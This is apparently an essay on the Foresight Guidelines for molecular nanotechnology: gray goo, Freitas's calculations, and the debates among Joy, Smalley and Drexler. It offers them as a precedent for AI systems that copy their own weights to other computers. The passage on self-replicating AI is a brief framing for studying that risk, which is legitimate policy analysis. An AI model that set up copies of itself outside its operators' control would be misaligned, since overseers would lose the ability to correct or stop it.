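# The nanotechnology guidelines against self-replicating machines as a precedent for AI

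## Background: why molecular manufacturing seemed to need machines that copy themselves

The Foresight Guidelines are a voluntary code for research on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed ability to build things to molecular precision under program control. According to Jacobstein's *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006), draft version 6 of the code, twelve people produced the first version during and after a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. They worried most about machines that could copy themselves in the open environment and, in the worst case, consume the biosphere to make more copies, a scenario known as gray goo. The drafters were trying to agree on limits for a self-copying technology that did not exist in 1999 and still does not.

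The workshop's two sponsors belonged to a small circle. They were the Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit that the engineer K. Eric Drexler founded to promote nanotechnology and prepare for its dangers, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing (IMM), which researched the same technology. In 2001 Drexler was chairman of Foresight and a research fellow at IMM, according to the author's note to his *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology* (2001). The field also had a company, Zyvex of Texas, which describes itself as the first molecular nanotechnology company in the United States.

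### From Feynman's talk to Drexler's assembler

The physicist Richard Feynman gave an after-dinner talk to the American Physical Society on 29 December 1959, later printed as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960). He began with information storage, calculating that the whole Encyclopaedia Britannica would fit on the head of a pin at 1/25,000 of its normal size. He then turned to machines, and cited living cells as evidence that very small things can do work as well as hold information, since cells move about and manufacture substances. He saw nothing in the laws of physics against placing atoms one at a time.

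Feynman proposed starting with ordinary machinery and using remote-controlled hands to build hands a quarter of their size, which would build hands a quarter of that size, and so on. A single tiny lathe would be of little use, so he proposed that each set of hands make ten of the next size down. Six rounds would make the tools about 4,000 times smaller and a million times more numerous. The tools multiply without copying themselves, because each one makes only smaller ones. Feynman did not use the word "nanotechnology", and the scientific literature hardly mentioned his talk until the 1980s, according to an article in Physics Today.

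Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, noted that cells already build proteins to atomic specification, and proposed designing new proteins to serve as the first tools. He matched parts of ordinary machines with parts of living things: collagen for cables, the rotating tail of a bacterium for a motor, enzymes and ribosomes for a production line, and genes for the stored program. Chemists at the time could not predict how a natural protein would fold, but Drexler argued that engineers only needed to design proteins whose folding they could predict. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has some 10^1300 possible sequences, so even if only one in 10^700 folded predictably, designers would have about 10^600 to choose from. Protein machines would then build a second generation of machines from stiffer materials that could work without water. Replicators do not appear in the paper, but it does contain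 a motive for building them, because Drexler expected full automation to push labour costs toward zero, including the labour of making more production equipment.

Drexler introduced the assembler in *Engines of Creation* (1986), in a passage reprinted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004). An assembler is a molecular machine that builds other structures by placing molecules one by one. Drexler pictured a box supporting a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long, with about a million atoms in the whole machine. Conveyors bring in raw molecules and fuel, and a reader behind the box runs a coded tape that tells the arm where to put each piece. He said that such a machine could not copy itself unaided, because it lacked materials, energy, instructions and the equipment to handle all three. So he added extra arms, chemical processors and a simple computer, estimated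 the total at less than 150 million atoms, and assumed a billion to leave a margin. This larger machine is a replicator, a system that can produce copies of itself.

Genetic engineers reprogram living things, so they can make only what living things can handle. In *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003), Glenn Reynolds, a law professor who took part in the Monterey workshop, compared this to a clothing industry that had to train spiders and silkworms. To show what assemblers would add, he compared them to computer-driven looms.

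Nobody has built a general-purpose molecular assembler, though chemists also use the term for narrower systems, as in the paper *A molecular assembler that produces polymers*. Drexler told Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that looked into the field, that his idea does not include a "universal assembler" able to make any possible object. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* (Bradford, Hutchings and colleagues, 2026) reports little success in the decades since with the kind of machines he did envisage. Most of the review covers the steady progress made with biological machinery.

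Laboratories can place only a few atoms. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes work at the Ottawa company CBN Nano Technologies with a scanning tunnelling microscope. This instrument normally images a surface by holding a sharp tip just above it and measuring a tiny current. In the inverted version, tall molecules standing on a surface act as the tips, and the experimenters build on a flat silicon chip above them. Each molecule holds up a pair of carbon atoms capped with iodine. The experimenters remove the iodine with a voltage, line up the chip, switch the voltage off and bring the chip and molecule together in steps of 50 picometres, less than half the length of the carbon pair. The pair bonds to the silicon, and its bond to the molecule breaks when the chip is pulled away.

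At 4 degrees above absolute zero, the team placed eighteen atoms, in nine pairs, in the shape of an X. Single placements succeeded in 184 of 197 attempts (93%), so nine in a row would all succeed only about half the time. Blue, Morin and colleagues at the same company also removed atoms (*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, 2026). Their first tool, on bare silicon, left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. After they replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon and shortened its legs, it pulled out silicon in all 163 attempts. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote both papers. This is progress toward Drexler's arm, but neither experiment involves a machine that makes machines, and his billion-atom replicator would have over fifty million times as many atoms as the X.

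### The throughput problem

Suppose someone built one working fabricator, a device that places atoms at the speed Drexler assumed, a million per second. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler explain how little it would make, and the arithmetic is easy to check. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the fabricator would place about 3 × 10^13 atoms in a year. A carbon atom weighs about 2 × 10^-23 grams, so the year's output would weigh about 6 × 10^-10 grams, or roughly a nanogram. Phoenix had already concluded in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003) that a single nanoscale fabricator cannot build products of everyday size. By his reckoning, it would take more than a billion years to make a gram.

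A kilogram is 10^12 nanograms, so an output of a kilogram a year takes about 10^12 fabricators. The trouble is where to get them. If one machine builds the others, and each takes the 1,000 seconds that Drexler allowed for a billion-atom device, the job lasts 10^15 seconds, which is about 32 million years. If every new machine joins in the building, the number doubles every 1,000 seconds:

- after 10 doublings there are about a thousand machines;
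- after 20, about a million;
- after 40, about 1.1 × 10^12, which is enough.

Forty doublings at 1,000 seconds each take about eleven hours. Drexler made the same comparison in 1986 with a replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals. Working alone, it would make 36 copies in ten hours, but if the copies also copied themselves, there would be over 68 billion (2^36). He added that they would weigh a ton in less than a day. This is correct, because producing a ton of carbon machines with a billion atoms each takes about 65 doublings, or some eighteen hours.

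The number of doublings increases only slightly when the target is much more ambitious. Open Philanthropy lists such a target from Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), which is to make a one-kilogram object in under 10^4 seconds with devices that perform more than a million operations a second. At one atom per operation, this requires about 5 × 10^15 devices. That is five thousand times as many, but making them takes only twelve more doublings.

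The time per doubling is much less certain. Drexler supported his figure of a million operations a second with two analogies. The fastest enzymes process almost a million molecules a second, and an arm fifty million times shorter than a human arm should be able to swing about fifty million times faster. These analogies show only that the speed is not absurd. An arm ten thousand times slower would take about four months to copy its machine, and because each machine would also produce less, making a kilogram a year would need about 53 doublings, or about seventeen years. Exponential growth would still be far faster than the alternative, but filling a bottle overnight would require a speed that no artificial device has come near.

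So copying looked like the easy way to get enough machines. An engineer would have to design and build only one, put it in a suitable chemical soup, and wait. The arithmetic requires machines to make more machines, but each machine does not have to carry everything needed to make another. Feynman's shrinking hands multiplied tenfold per round without that ability. Reynolds wrote in 2003 that assemblers would not have to be able to reproduce. By version 6 of the Guidelines, Jacobstein held that molecular manufacturing needs no self-sufficient replicators, in development or in use, because factories of specialised tools could do the work. The early literature had not distinguished growth in the number of machines from self-sufficiency in each machine, and the Guidelines needed a definition that did.

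### What makes a replicator autonomous

Version 6 supplies one. An autonomous replicator is a device that contains both of the following:

1. mechanisms for processing materials and fabricating parts, sufficient to build a device like itself;
2. design instructions, and mechanisms for interpreting them, sufficient to direct that work.

A device that lacks either is not an autonomous replicator, whatever else it can do. Three familiar things show where the line falls.

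Jacobstein uses blacksmiths' tools as an example of how people make tools with tools. With a hammer, tongs, anvil and forge, a smith can make another hammer, another pair of tongs and, with enough trouble, another anvil. The tools come close to passing the fabrication test, if the smith's labor is allowed. They fail the instructions test completely, because the plan is in the smith's head. The tools and smith together do replicate the tools, which makes them a replicator in the broad sense, but one that works only with outside help.

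A ribosome, the particle that builds proteins in every living cell, is a harder case because it is programmable. It reads a strand of RNA that the cell has copied from its DNA and links amino acids in the order that the strand specifies. The ribosome that Drexler described in 1981 contains more than 50 different proteins, all of which ribosomes can make. But a ribosome doesn't carry its own instructions, and it makes nothing without RNA from elsewhere. It also can't make all of its own parts, since other enzymes make the RNA that accounts for much of its bulk. A virus does contain its own instructions, but it needs a cell's ribosomes to carry them out.

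A bacterium can copy itself because it has the enzymes and ribosomes to build every part of a new bacterium, DNA that describes those parts, and the machinery to read the DNA. Drexler used bacteria as his benchmark, and noted that his replicator would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes under good conditions.

The definition does not specify where the materials and energy come from. Drexler's replicator in its bottle would count as autonomous, even though it would stop when the chemicals ran out. A soil bacterium, by contrast, finds its own food. A useful term for machines that could do the same in an uncontrolled environment is free-ranging replicators, and only a free-ranging replicator could produce gray goo. An outside input is anything that a system needs in order to run or copy itself and can get only from someone else. The smith is an outside input for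 the hammer and tongs, as messenger RNA is for the ribosome and the chemicals are for the replicator in the bottle.

### The terms for AI

A trained AI model consists of its weights, a file of numbers. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, which means loading the weights onto processors and computing outputs from inputs. An AI agent is a model that software connects to tools in a loop, so that its outputs start programs, send messages or operate other computers, and the results come back as new input. AI self-replication means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself, including its weights, on other computers. Such a system is a replicator in the broad sense, though it builds nothing out of atoms, and like the machines in the bottle it needs things from outside. Nanotechnologists responded to molecular replicators with a norm against autonomous ones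 and with designs that stop when an outside input is missing. The question is whether that norm and those designs are any help with AI systems that copy themselves.

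## The gray goo debate, 1986 to 2004

Drexler described the danger in *Engines of Creation*, the book that introduced the assembler. In a chapter titled "Engines of Destruction", he imagined artificial plants, with leaves no more efficient than solar cells, that would crowd out real ones. He also imagined tough artificial bacteria that could eat anything, drift like pollen and turn the biosphere to dust within days. He pointed out that people already had trouble controlling viruses and fruit flies. Nanotechnology enthusiasts called the scenario gray goo, though the machines need be neither gray nor gooey. The name was meant to convey that something could wipe out life and still be less inspiring than crabgrass. Freitas and Merkle reprint his conclusion that "We cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers." He was thinking of a simple laboratory accident, which he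 and his closest allies no longer considered likely by 2004.

### Joy's case for giving research up

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) brought the warning to readers of Wired in April 2000. Bill Joy had cofounded Sun Microsystems and written much of the Berkeley version of Unix. Markoff (2000), reporting on the essay as the issue went on sale, called him an unlikely prophet.

Joy argued that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics share a dangerous ability to copy themselves, so one robot could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He had worked on computer networks for much of 25 years and thought that runaway copying there could at worst disable a machine or bring down a network, but that it could do far more damage in the physical world. He also expected small groups to be able to use these technologies because they would need only knowledge,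 whereas nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information.

Drexler had suggested an active shield, a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of nanomachines that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy objected that nothing could stop such a shield from attacking the biosphere itself, as a faulty immune system attacks the body. He thought the only realistic course was relinquishment, which meant that people would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the unilateral American decision to abandon biological weapons, which was followed by international treaties on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. He admitted that commercial research would be harder to police than military research. He also wanted scientists to adopt a strong code of conduct, and the Foresight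 drafters were already writing one for their field.

The biological weapons precedent is weaker than Joy acknowledged. The 1972 convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme for years after signing it.

In *Promise and Peril* (2000), Kurzweil replied that the technologies were inevitable and argued for ethical guidelines and oversight instead. Freitas and Merkle added that a ban would fail and would mostly slow the responsible groups, who would otherwise be building defences. They quote Reynolds on a British law of 1875 that barred private experiments with explosives and rockets. He claims that because of this law, German missiles fell on London and British missiles did not fall on Germany. The comparison is weak, because the law covered only private work in one country, while Joy wanted an international ban with inspections. Joy did shift his position,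 and Freitas and Merkle quote him in late 2003 as wanting to "give the good guys a head start".

### Freitas's calculations

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), published the same month, Robert Freitas of Zyvex calculated how fast gray goo could spread, which Joy had not done. He called the scenario "global ecophagy", meaning the eating of the environment.

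Freitas first considered what the machines could live on. Rock contains plenty of silicon and aluminium but almost no usable energy. Natural radioactivity in the crust yields less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, and he estimated that nanomachines need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre. Living matter supplies both carbon and fuel. The biosphere holds about 1.1 × 10^15 kilograms of carbon, so he put the maximum mass of carbon-based machines at about 1.2 × 10^15 kilograms.

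The smallest machine that could do the job, by his estimate, would have two of Drexler's arms, a simple computer and about 70 million atoms. It would weigh 1.7 × 10^-18 kilograms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. A population that grows as fast as possible follows the formula

M(t) = M₀ e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the starting mass, t is the elapsed time and τ (tau) is the time that a machine takes to build its own mass. Solving for t gives

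t = τ ln(M/M₀) = 100 s × ln(1.2 × 10^15 / 1.7 × 10^-18) ≈ 100 s × 76 = 7,600 s

The formula implies that a single machine could convert the biosphere in a little over two hours if every finished part starts work at once. If each machine must be complete before it starts work, the mass doubles every 100 seconds, and conversion takes about 109 doublings, or three hours.

These figures assume that food is always within reach, that it has the right composition, and that heat does not build up. Freitas examined each assumption.

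Machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second would need about two million seconds, most of a month, to spread around the globe from one point. The time falls with the square root of the number of release points, to six hours for 10,000 evenly spaced sites and 40 minutes for a million. Freitas concluded that dispersal time alone could not rule out a very fast conversion. But somebody would first have to distribute the machines to those sites, perhaps by aircraft, so machines released in the laboratory accident Drexler described would still take most of a month to spread.

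Existing designs for carbon-based machines also contain roughly 4 to 8 percent sulfur by weight, while the human body, which Freitas used as his sample of living matter, contains about 0.2 percent. A machine that had to gather enough sulfur would take 19 to 41 times as long to copy itself, so a copying time of two hours would become, at worst, three and a half days. Freitas thought that designers could probably reduce such delays by choosing materials carefully.

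Waste heat is a much firmer limit. Drexler had estimated that ordinary molecular manufacturing would release about 100 megajoules per kilogram of product. The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, at a rate proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. In Freitas's simple model, the Earth absorbs 1.75 × 10^17 watts of sunlight and is in balance at about 281 kelvin (8°C). If the machines warmed it by 4 degrees, it would radiate about 1.85 × 10^17 watts, so they could release about 10^16 watts of waste heat. His figures imply that the last doubling would release about 5 × 10^23 joules. At 10^16 watts, that would take 5 × 10^7 seconds, hence his estimate of about 20 months. He chose 4 degrees because he thought climatologists would notice that much warming immediately.

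Faster machines would heat the planet more. The table converts some of Freitas's results for the shortest possible final doubling into everyday units.

| Heat released per kilogram built | Earth at 285 K (4°C warmer) | Earth at 300 K (19°C warmer) | Earth at 373 K (water boils) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MJ | 19 months | 4 months | 12 days |
| 10 MJ | 2 months | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 0.1 MJ | 14 hours | 3 hours | 17 minutes |

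Even if the machines could withstand the heat, the organic matter they live on would boil, decompose or burn. A two-hour conversion at 100 megajoules per kilogram is therefore impossible.

Heat would also slow growth long before the machines consumed the biosphere. If they copied themselves every 100 seconds and the Earth warmed to 300 kelvin, they would multiply freely until they weighed about 5 × 10^10 kilograms, or 0.001 percent of all living matter. After that, the planet could not shed heat any faster, so the machines could build only at a constant rate and each doubling would take twice as long as the one before. Freitas calculated that the last 17 doublings would take about seven months. Neither the seven months nor the 20 months is accurate to better than a factor of two. For the last doubling, he counted the heat of converting the whole biosphere, though half of it would already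 be gone. He also left the earlier heat-limited doublings out of the 20 months, though he included them in the seven. Machines that consumed biomass very slowly to stay cool might not keep up with regrowth, which he put at between 0.4 and 10 percent of the biosphere's mass a year.

Some indirect routes would give less warning. The machines might first multiply on methane under the seabed, on bare rock, or in the air as solar-powered dust that takes its carbon from carbon dioxide. Freitas calculated that the dust could block 1 percent of sunlight after 1.85 days, which was about the smallest change that instruments of the time could detect. It would reach what he called full opacity only three and a half hours later. Finer dust monitors might detect it earlier. As a defence, he proposed stationing 88 kilograms of machines that cannot copy themselves at each of a million sites. They would drag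 a net of carbon fibres through the whole atmosphere in about a day. That is much longer than three and a half hours, but the dust's growth would stop accelerating once it shaded itself, and he expected the net to catch up.

His first policy recommendation was an immediate international moratorium on "artificial life" built as nonbiological hardware, by which he meant autonomous foraging, or free-ranging, replicators. He exempted genetic engineering, because American guidelines already covered it, and software simulations, which he considered essential preparation. He noted that safer ways to replicate were already well known, such as the broadcast architecture, in which machines act only on instructions from outside. He also wanted satellites to watch the Earth's surface continuously for hot spots, and a long research programme on countermeasures. He did not expect gray goo to arise by accident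 alone, because a machine that can digest every kind of living matter would take long and deliberate work to design.

### Finney's objections

On 13 May 2000, the programmer Hal Finney posted *Freitas on Gray Goo* to a mailing list whose members had war-gamed the scenario at length. Finney (2000) thanked Freitas for bringing numbers to a vague debate, then disputed his conclusions.

He called the 20 months absurd, because the figure applies only if the machines try to consume the whole biosphere without anyone noticing. People would notice if New York were destroyed, regardless of the average temperature. This objection does not affect Freitas's claim that people would detect the machines, but it means the 20 months can't be read as a forecast of how long people would have to respond.

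Finney's objection to the energy figure is more serious, because every time in the table is proportional to it. Drexler's figure of 100 megajoules was for systems whose designers were not trying to save energy, but designers of stealthy machines would try to. Plants release only 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. At 10 megajoules, the seven months become three weeks. Freitas had argued that early machines would need complicated chemistry to digest so many kinds of food and were unlikely to be much more efficient than enzymes. This is reasonable for a first generation, but it is a guess about engineering rather than a physical limit. Finney was wrong, though, to suggest that the best designs could finish in as little as 76 seconds, because that figure ignores heat. The table gives 17 minutes for the last doubling alone.

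Finney also thought that Freitas had treated detection as the hard part and defence as easy. One proposed defence was a force of 10^21 tiny machines that would inspect every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney thought this would be among the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable, yet Freitas had assumed it would face goo less efficient than a green plant. By the time anyone could build such a shield, he wrote, the goo could have destroyed the world ten times over. This is his most damaging point, since Freitas's optimism depends on defences being ready in time. Freitas and Merkle record that Joy also rejected a shield as "outlandishly dangerous". Neither criticism applies to the proposed moratorium, because it does not depend on a shield.

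### Smalley and Drexler on whether assemblers are possible

All of this matters only if someone can build an assembler. Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes (hollow carbon molecules), argued in Scientific American in September 2001 that nobody can. Foresight Institute, which is not a neutral party, attributes his article to fear that Joy's essay would threaten government funding. Smalley did believe that talk of the dangers put public support for nanotechnology at risk.

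Freitas and Merkle described Smalley's two objections to assemblers. In an ordinary chemical reaction, Smalley wrote, five to fifteen atoms move together in a space no more than a nanometre across. An assembler would need a manipulator for each atom, and the manipulators would not all fit because they are made of atoms too. This is the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem is that an atom would often bond to the manipulator, which then could not release it in the right place. Freitas and Merkle replied that many reactions involve only two reactants, so one can sit on a surface while a single tip brings the other, as experimenters had already shown with a scanning tunnelling microscope. They added that ribosomes build precise molecules without either problem.

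*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of four letters between the two men in the trade magazine Chemical & Engineering News. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed machines with fingers to handle individual atoms. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours. He added that enzymes and ribosomes do not need fingers either.

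Smalley focused on the enzymes, asking where a nanobot would get them and whether it had a living cell inside. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, and cannot make silicon, steel, copper or most of the other materials of modern technology. He added that if Drexler had an equally precise chemistry that worked without water, chemists had failed to find it for centuries. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes or cells. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together, and he argued that precise positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together no more guarantees the desired reaction than pushing a boy and a girl together makes them fall in love. He said the list of reactions that worked reliably this way would be "very, very short". He took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as an admission that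 the idea could not work.

Drexler cited his theoretical book and computer calculations, but he named no tested set of reactions that could build even one part of an assembler. Smalley never showed that precise chemistry needs a liquid, and he did not respond when Drexler mentioned that chemists already make diamond and semiconductors from vapour. Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004) reprints a later letter in which Drexler claimed that no scientist who shared Smalley's conclusions would endorse Smalley's argument about water. In 2026, Cowie and colleagues placed carbon pairs on silicon at a temperature where no liquid water can exist. Their result counts against Smalley's claim about liquids but fits his prediction of a short list.

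Freitas and Merkle also noted that both "fingers" objections concern placing molecules, not replication. Bacteria copy themselves, so even a proof that diamond machines are impossible would not rule out every artificial replicator.

Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) was more cautious. Drexler's machines break no law of physics, but at that scale fluids behave as if they were very thick, surfaces stick together, and molecules constantly jostle every part. Life has been adapting to these conditions for billions of years. To make gray goo, engineers would have to design something better adapted to the Earth than life is, which the article called unrealistic for at least the next 20 years. It left open whether this is possible in principle, which depends on how close evolution has come to the best design.

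### How the fear spread

By the time the letters appeared, the idea had reached people who had never heard of Drexler. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) features swarms of tiny, flying, evolving robots that infect people and, according to University of Toronto Magazine, make them melt. Baum cited the novel and Joy's essay as notable examples of how the darker side of nanotechnology had entered public consciousness. In 2003, after Prince Charles had raised the risks of nanotechnology with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, British newspapers reported that he feared gray goo. In 2004 he wrote that he had never used the expression and that such robots belonged in science fiction.

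Also in 2003, the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study the benefits and risks of nanotechnology. Their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, came out in July 2004. The academies judged self-replicating machines to be too far in the future to concern regulators, and they paid much more attention to whether nanoparticles might be toxic. Their judgment about timing has held up, since nobody has built such a machine 22 years later, but they did not settle whether anyone could.

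In June 2004, a few weeks before that report, Drexler and Phoenix published their argument that fixed factories make replicators unnecessary. The publisher, the Institute of Physics, announced it with a press release titled *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004). In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler complained that one Australian newspaper had reported him as saying that there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology and, two sentences later, that it might produce powerful weapons. He wished he had chosen a less catchy name than "grey goo" and had described desktop factories sooner.

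Drexler did not claim that gray goo was impossible. In their paper, he and Phoenix wrote that governments "can and should" prohibit anything resembling a dangerous replicator, a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Phoenix cofounded, also said that gray goo could not arise by accident. It said gray goo would need five abilities in one tiny package: to move around, shield itself, carry its own plans, digest random chemicals and build. The group worried instead about blackmailers, and about hobbyists like those who release computer viruses.

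Drexler called gray goo an "obsolete distraction" that had harmed the debate in two ways. Researchers who wanted to distance themselves from it had denied that molecular manufacturing was possible. In a later edition of his book, Drexler wrote that the subject became taboo in the United States for a decade. The scenario had also drawn attention away from how people competing for wealth and military advantage might deliberately use a powerful new technology. He and Phoenix argued that weapons that do not copy themselves would be easier to build than gray goo and more likely to attract investment.

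## What the Foresight Guidelines said, from 1999 to 2006

Twelve people met in Monterey from 19 to 21 February 1999 to start drafting the guidelines, more than a year before Joy's essay brought gray goo to a wide public. They were Eric Drexler, Glenn Reynolds, Ralph Merkle, Neil Jacobstein, Christine Peterson, Philippe Van Nedervelde, Pat Parker, Ed Niehaus, Mark Miller, Tanya Jones, Greg Burch and James Bennett. By the time they published the guidelines, Peterson was president of the Foresight Institute, Jacobstein was chairman of IMM and Merkle was a principal fellow at Zyvex, so several of the drafters also hoped to build the technology. The group wanted the organisations that sponsored such research to adopt the guidelines voluntarily.

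### From the workshop to version 3.7

The group planned to review its draft privately, discuss it at Foresight meetings during 1999 and then post it on the web for comment. Jacobstein led discussions in May and November of that year, and in June Merkle attached the draft to his testimony before Congress. In *Nanotechnology and molecular manufacturing*, a talk at Stanford in January 2000, Jacobstein explained why he wanted rules so early. He expected officials who noticed a danger to regulate by reflex, and he wanted researchers to understand the risks and regulate themselves first. Researchers he had informally polled estimated that the technology was about fifteen years away.

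The drafters were still debating whether the text was ready when Wired published Joy's essay in April 2000. Freitas reviewed the draft critically, Merkle and Jacobstein revised it, and Jacobstein took version 3.6 to a Foresight meeting in Palo Alto in May. Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000), the meeting's topics list, also includes a session on nanoweapons, in which Jacobstein asked whether a ban could be enforced or would only endanger the countries that honoured it.

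Foresight invited Joy to the session on the Guidelines. He had just urged researchers to give up the technology, but he suggested several improvements, including a requirement that developers carry insurance. Jacobstein worked the comments into version 3.7, which Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) announced on 14 June 2000 as the first public version.

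### The rules of version 3.7

Version 3.7, as the Foresight Institute posted it, has eight general principles, seven development principles and six design guidelines.

The central rule is that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". It is the only one of the thirteen development and design rules with the word "must". The others are about what developers "should" do or what the drafters discourage. The central rule forbids free-ranging replicators but allows autonomous ones, which carry their own plans. Another rule is that designers should encrypt the plans of any self-replicating device that carries enough information to describe its own manufacture, which would be pointless if the drafters had meant to forbid such devices.

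The drafters discouraged evolution in any self-replicating manufacturing system, discouraged mutation outside sealed laboratories, and asked for error-free copying of information. They relied on encryption to achieve this. A bacterium with one changed letter in its DNA usually survives, and occasionally does better than its parent. If a machine's plan is encrypted so that any copying error scrambles all of it, the altered copy can't build anything, and natural selection has no variants to act on. Encryption does not stop a designer who holds the key from changing the plan on purpose. Merkle was a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, which may explain the prominence of encryption. The physicist Freeman Dyson, whose comments Freitas and Merkle quote, was most interested in encryption as a defence against hijacking, and wondered whether living cells had evolved something similar against viruses.

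The Foresight Guidelines called for device designs that limit proliferation and let people trace any replicating system, and for replication systems that generate audit trails. They also recommended encrypted instruction sets to discourage piracy. They did not specify what an audit trail should record, or who should keep and check it.

The Guidelines said that anyone should be able to get the products of molecular manufacturing, unless a product threatens global security. The tools for developing the technology should go, whenever possible, only to responsible actors who have agreed to use the Guidelines. Governments, companies and individuals who refuse to follow responsible principles should, if possible, be at a disadvantage in access to intellectual property, technology and markets. This was the closest thing to a sanction that the drafters could hope to apply themselves, and it could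 work only if those who followed the Guidelines had something that outsiders needed. In 2000 they had designs and simulations, most of which were already published.

Developers who certify that they comply could receive discounts on their insurance. This is milder than Joy's suggestion, because version 3.7 doesn't require anyone to buy insurance, and a discount matters only to developers who do. Insurers would also have had trouble setting a price, since no one had ever made a claim for damage by a molecular machine.

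**Built-in safety.** Designs should include safety mechanisms, and the same list of them appears twice, once among the general principles and once among the design guidelines:

- absolute dependence on a single artificial fuel, or on artificial "vitamins", that no natural environment contains;
- dependence on broadcast transmissions for replication, and in some cases for operation;
- control signals that run through the whole device, so that its subassemblies cannot work independently;
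- a programmed termination date;
- other safety innovations that researchers might develop for the purpose.

The drafters called for more research on all of these. Jacobstein announced a later conference talk in *Technical Considerations in the Foresight Guidelines for Nanotechnology Development* and listed the safeguards' technical strengths and weaknesses among the questions still to address.

### Version 4 and the scorecards

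Jacobstein rewrote the Guidelines in 2004, and the Foresight Institute published the result as version 4. Version 3.7 had ruled out only replicators that could copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Under version 4, molecular manufacturing systems should use no self-replicating machines at all. This was the most important change in substance, and it came from Drexler and Phoenix's June 2004 paper on fixed factories.

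The drafters could then relax the rules on everything else. Version 3.7 restricted who could have development tools for molecular manufacturing in general. Version 4 restricted only access to the means of making self-replicating systems, and left access to other molecular manufacturing systems unrestricted unless a system posed a specific risk.

The new rule had two problems. First, both the professional and the industry guidelines also say that developers should avoid self-replicating systems "except in approved and controlled circumstances", but they don't say who would give the approval. Second, version 4 defined a self-replicating machine as one that has both the machinery and the instructions to copy itself, while a further rule required every such machine to depend absolutely on something from outside, such as externally supplied information. A machine that has to receive its building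 instructions from outside doesn't meet that definition. Version 6 kept the definition only for autonomous replicators and introduced a separate term for replicators that depend on outside help.

Jacobstein also turned the Guidelines into three scorecards, because he had noticed that companies and government agencies increasingly used self-assessment in their quality programmes. Users score themselves on each item from 0 (no compliance) to 5 (high compliance). The cards for professionals and industry each have eight items and a maximum of 40 points, and the card for governments has eleven items and a maximum of 55.

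An imaginary company sells carbon nanotubes and has a small group designing a fixed molecular fabricator, which cannot copy itself. The company filters the air in its workshop but has not paid for any toxicology studies. It logs who receives its design files, but its devices keep no records and it has not encrypted their instructions. In its second year, it secretly builds a free-ranging replicator that carries an encrypted plan. The table shows how the company would score in each year under an honest assessment.

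| Item on the industry card (shortened) | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation fits the risks of the company's technology | 3 | 3 |
| The company distinguishes self-replicating machines from others | 5 | 5 |
| Its manufacturing systems use no self-replicating machines | 5 | 0 |
| Its device designs limit proliferation and leave audit trails | 2 | 0 |
| It encrypts instruction sets | 0 | 5 |
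| It avoids self-replicating systems, except with approval and controls | 5 | 0 |
| Any self-replicating machine needs something that only people provide | 5 | 0 |
| Any self-replicating machine is incapable of evolving | 5 | 5 |
| **Total out of 40** | **30** | **18** |

The card is useful in the first year, because a manager can see from it that the company should encrypt its files and commission some toxicology. But ten of the 30 points mean very little, because the last two items concern self-replicating machines "if any". The company has none, and the card has no way to mark an item as not applicable.

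In the second year the company has built what the Guidelines exist to prevent, yet it still gets nearly half marks because the points add up, so good encryption partly offsets a forbidden machine. The zeros are visible in the individual items, but someone reading only the total might think the company had only minor paperwork problems. A pass-or-fail rule on replicators would have fixed this.

Dishonesty is harder to fix, because each company fills in its own card and does not have to supply evidence. Even the least compliant company can write 5 in every row. Jacobstein did not present the cards as an audit, and version 4 says the scoring need not be precise to get people to assess themselves. But the government card also calls for insurance discounts for organisations that certify compliance, and a self-scored card is poor grounds for a discount. The same item would require organisations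 that use advanced forms of the technology to give third-party inspectors access. Inspectors might find an undisclosed replicator, but only if the company let them into the right laboratory.

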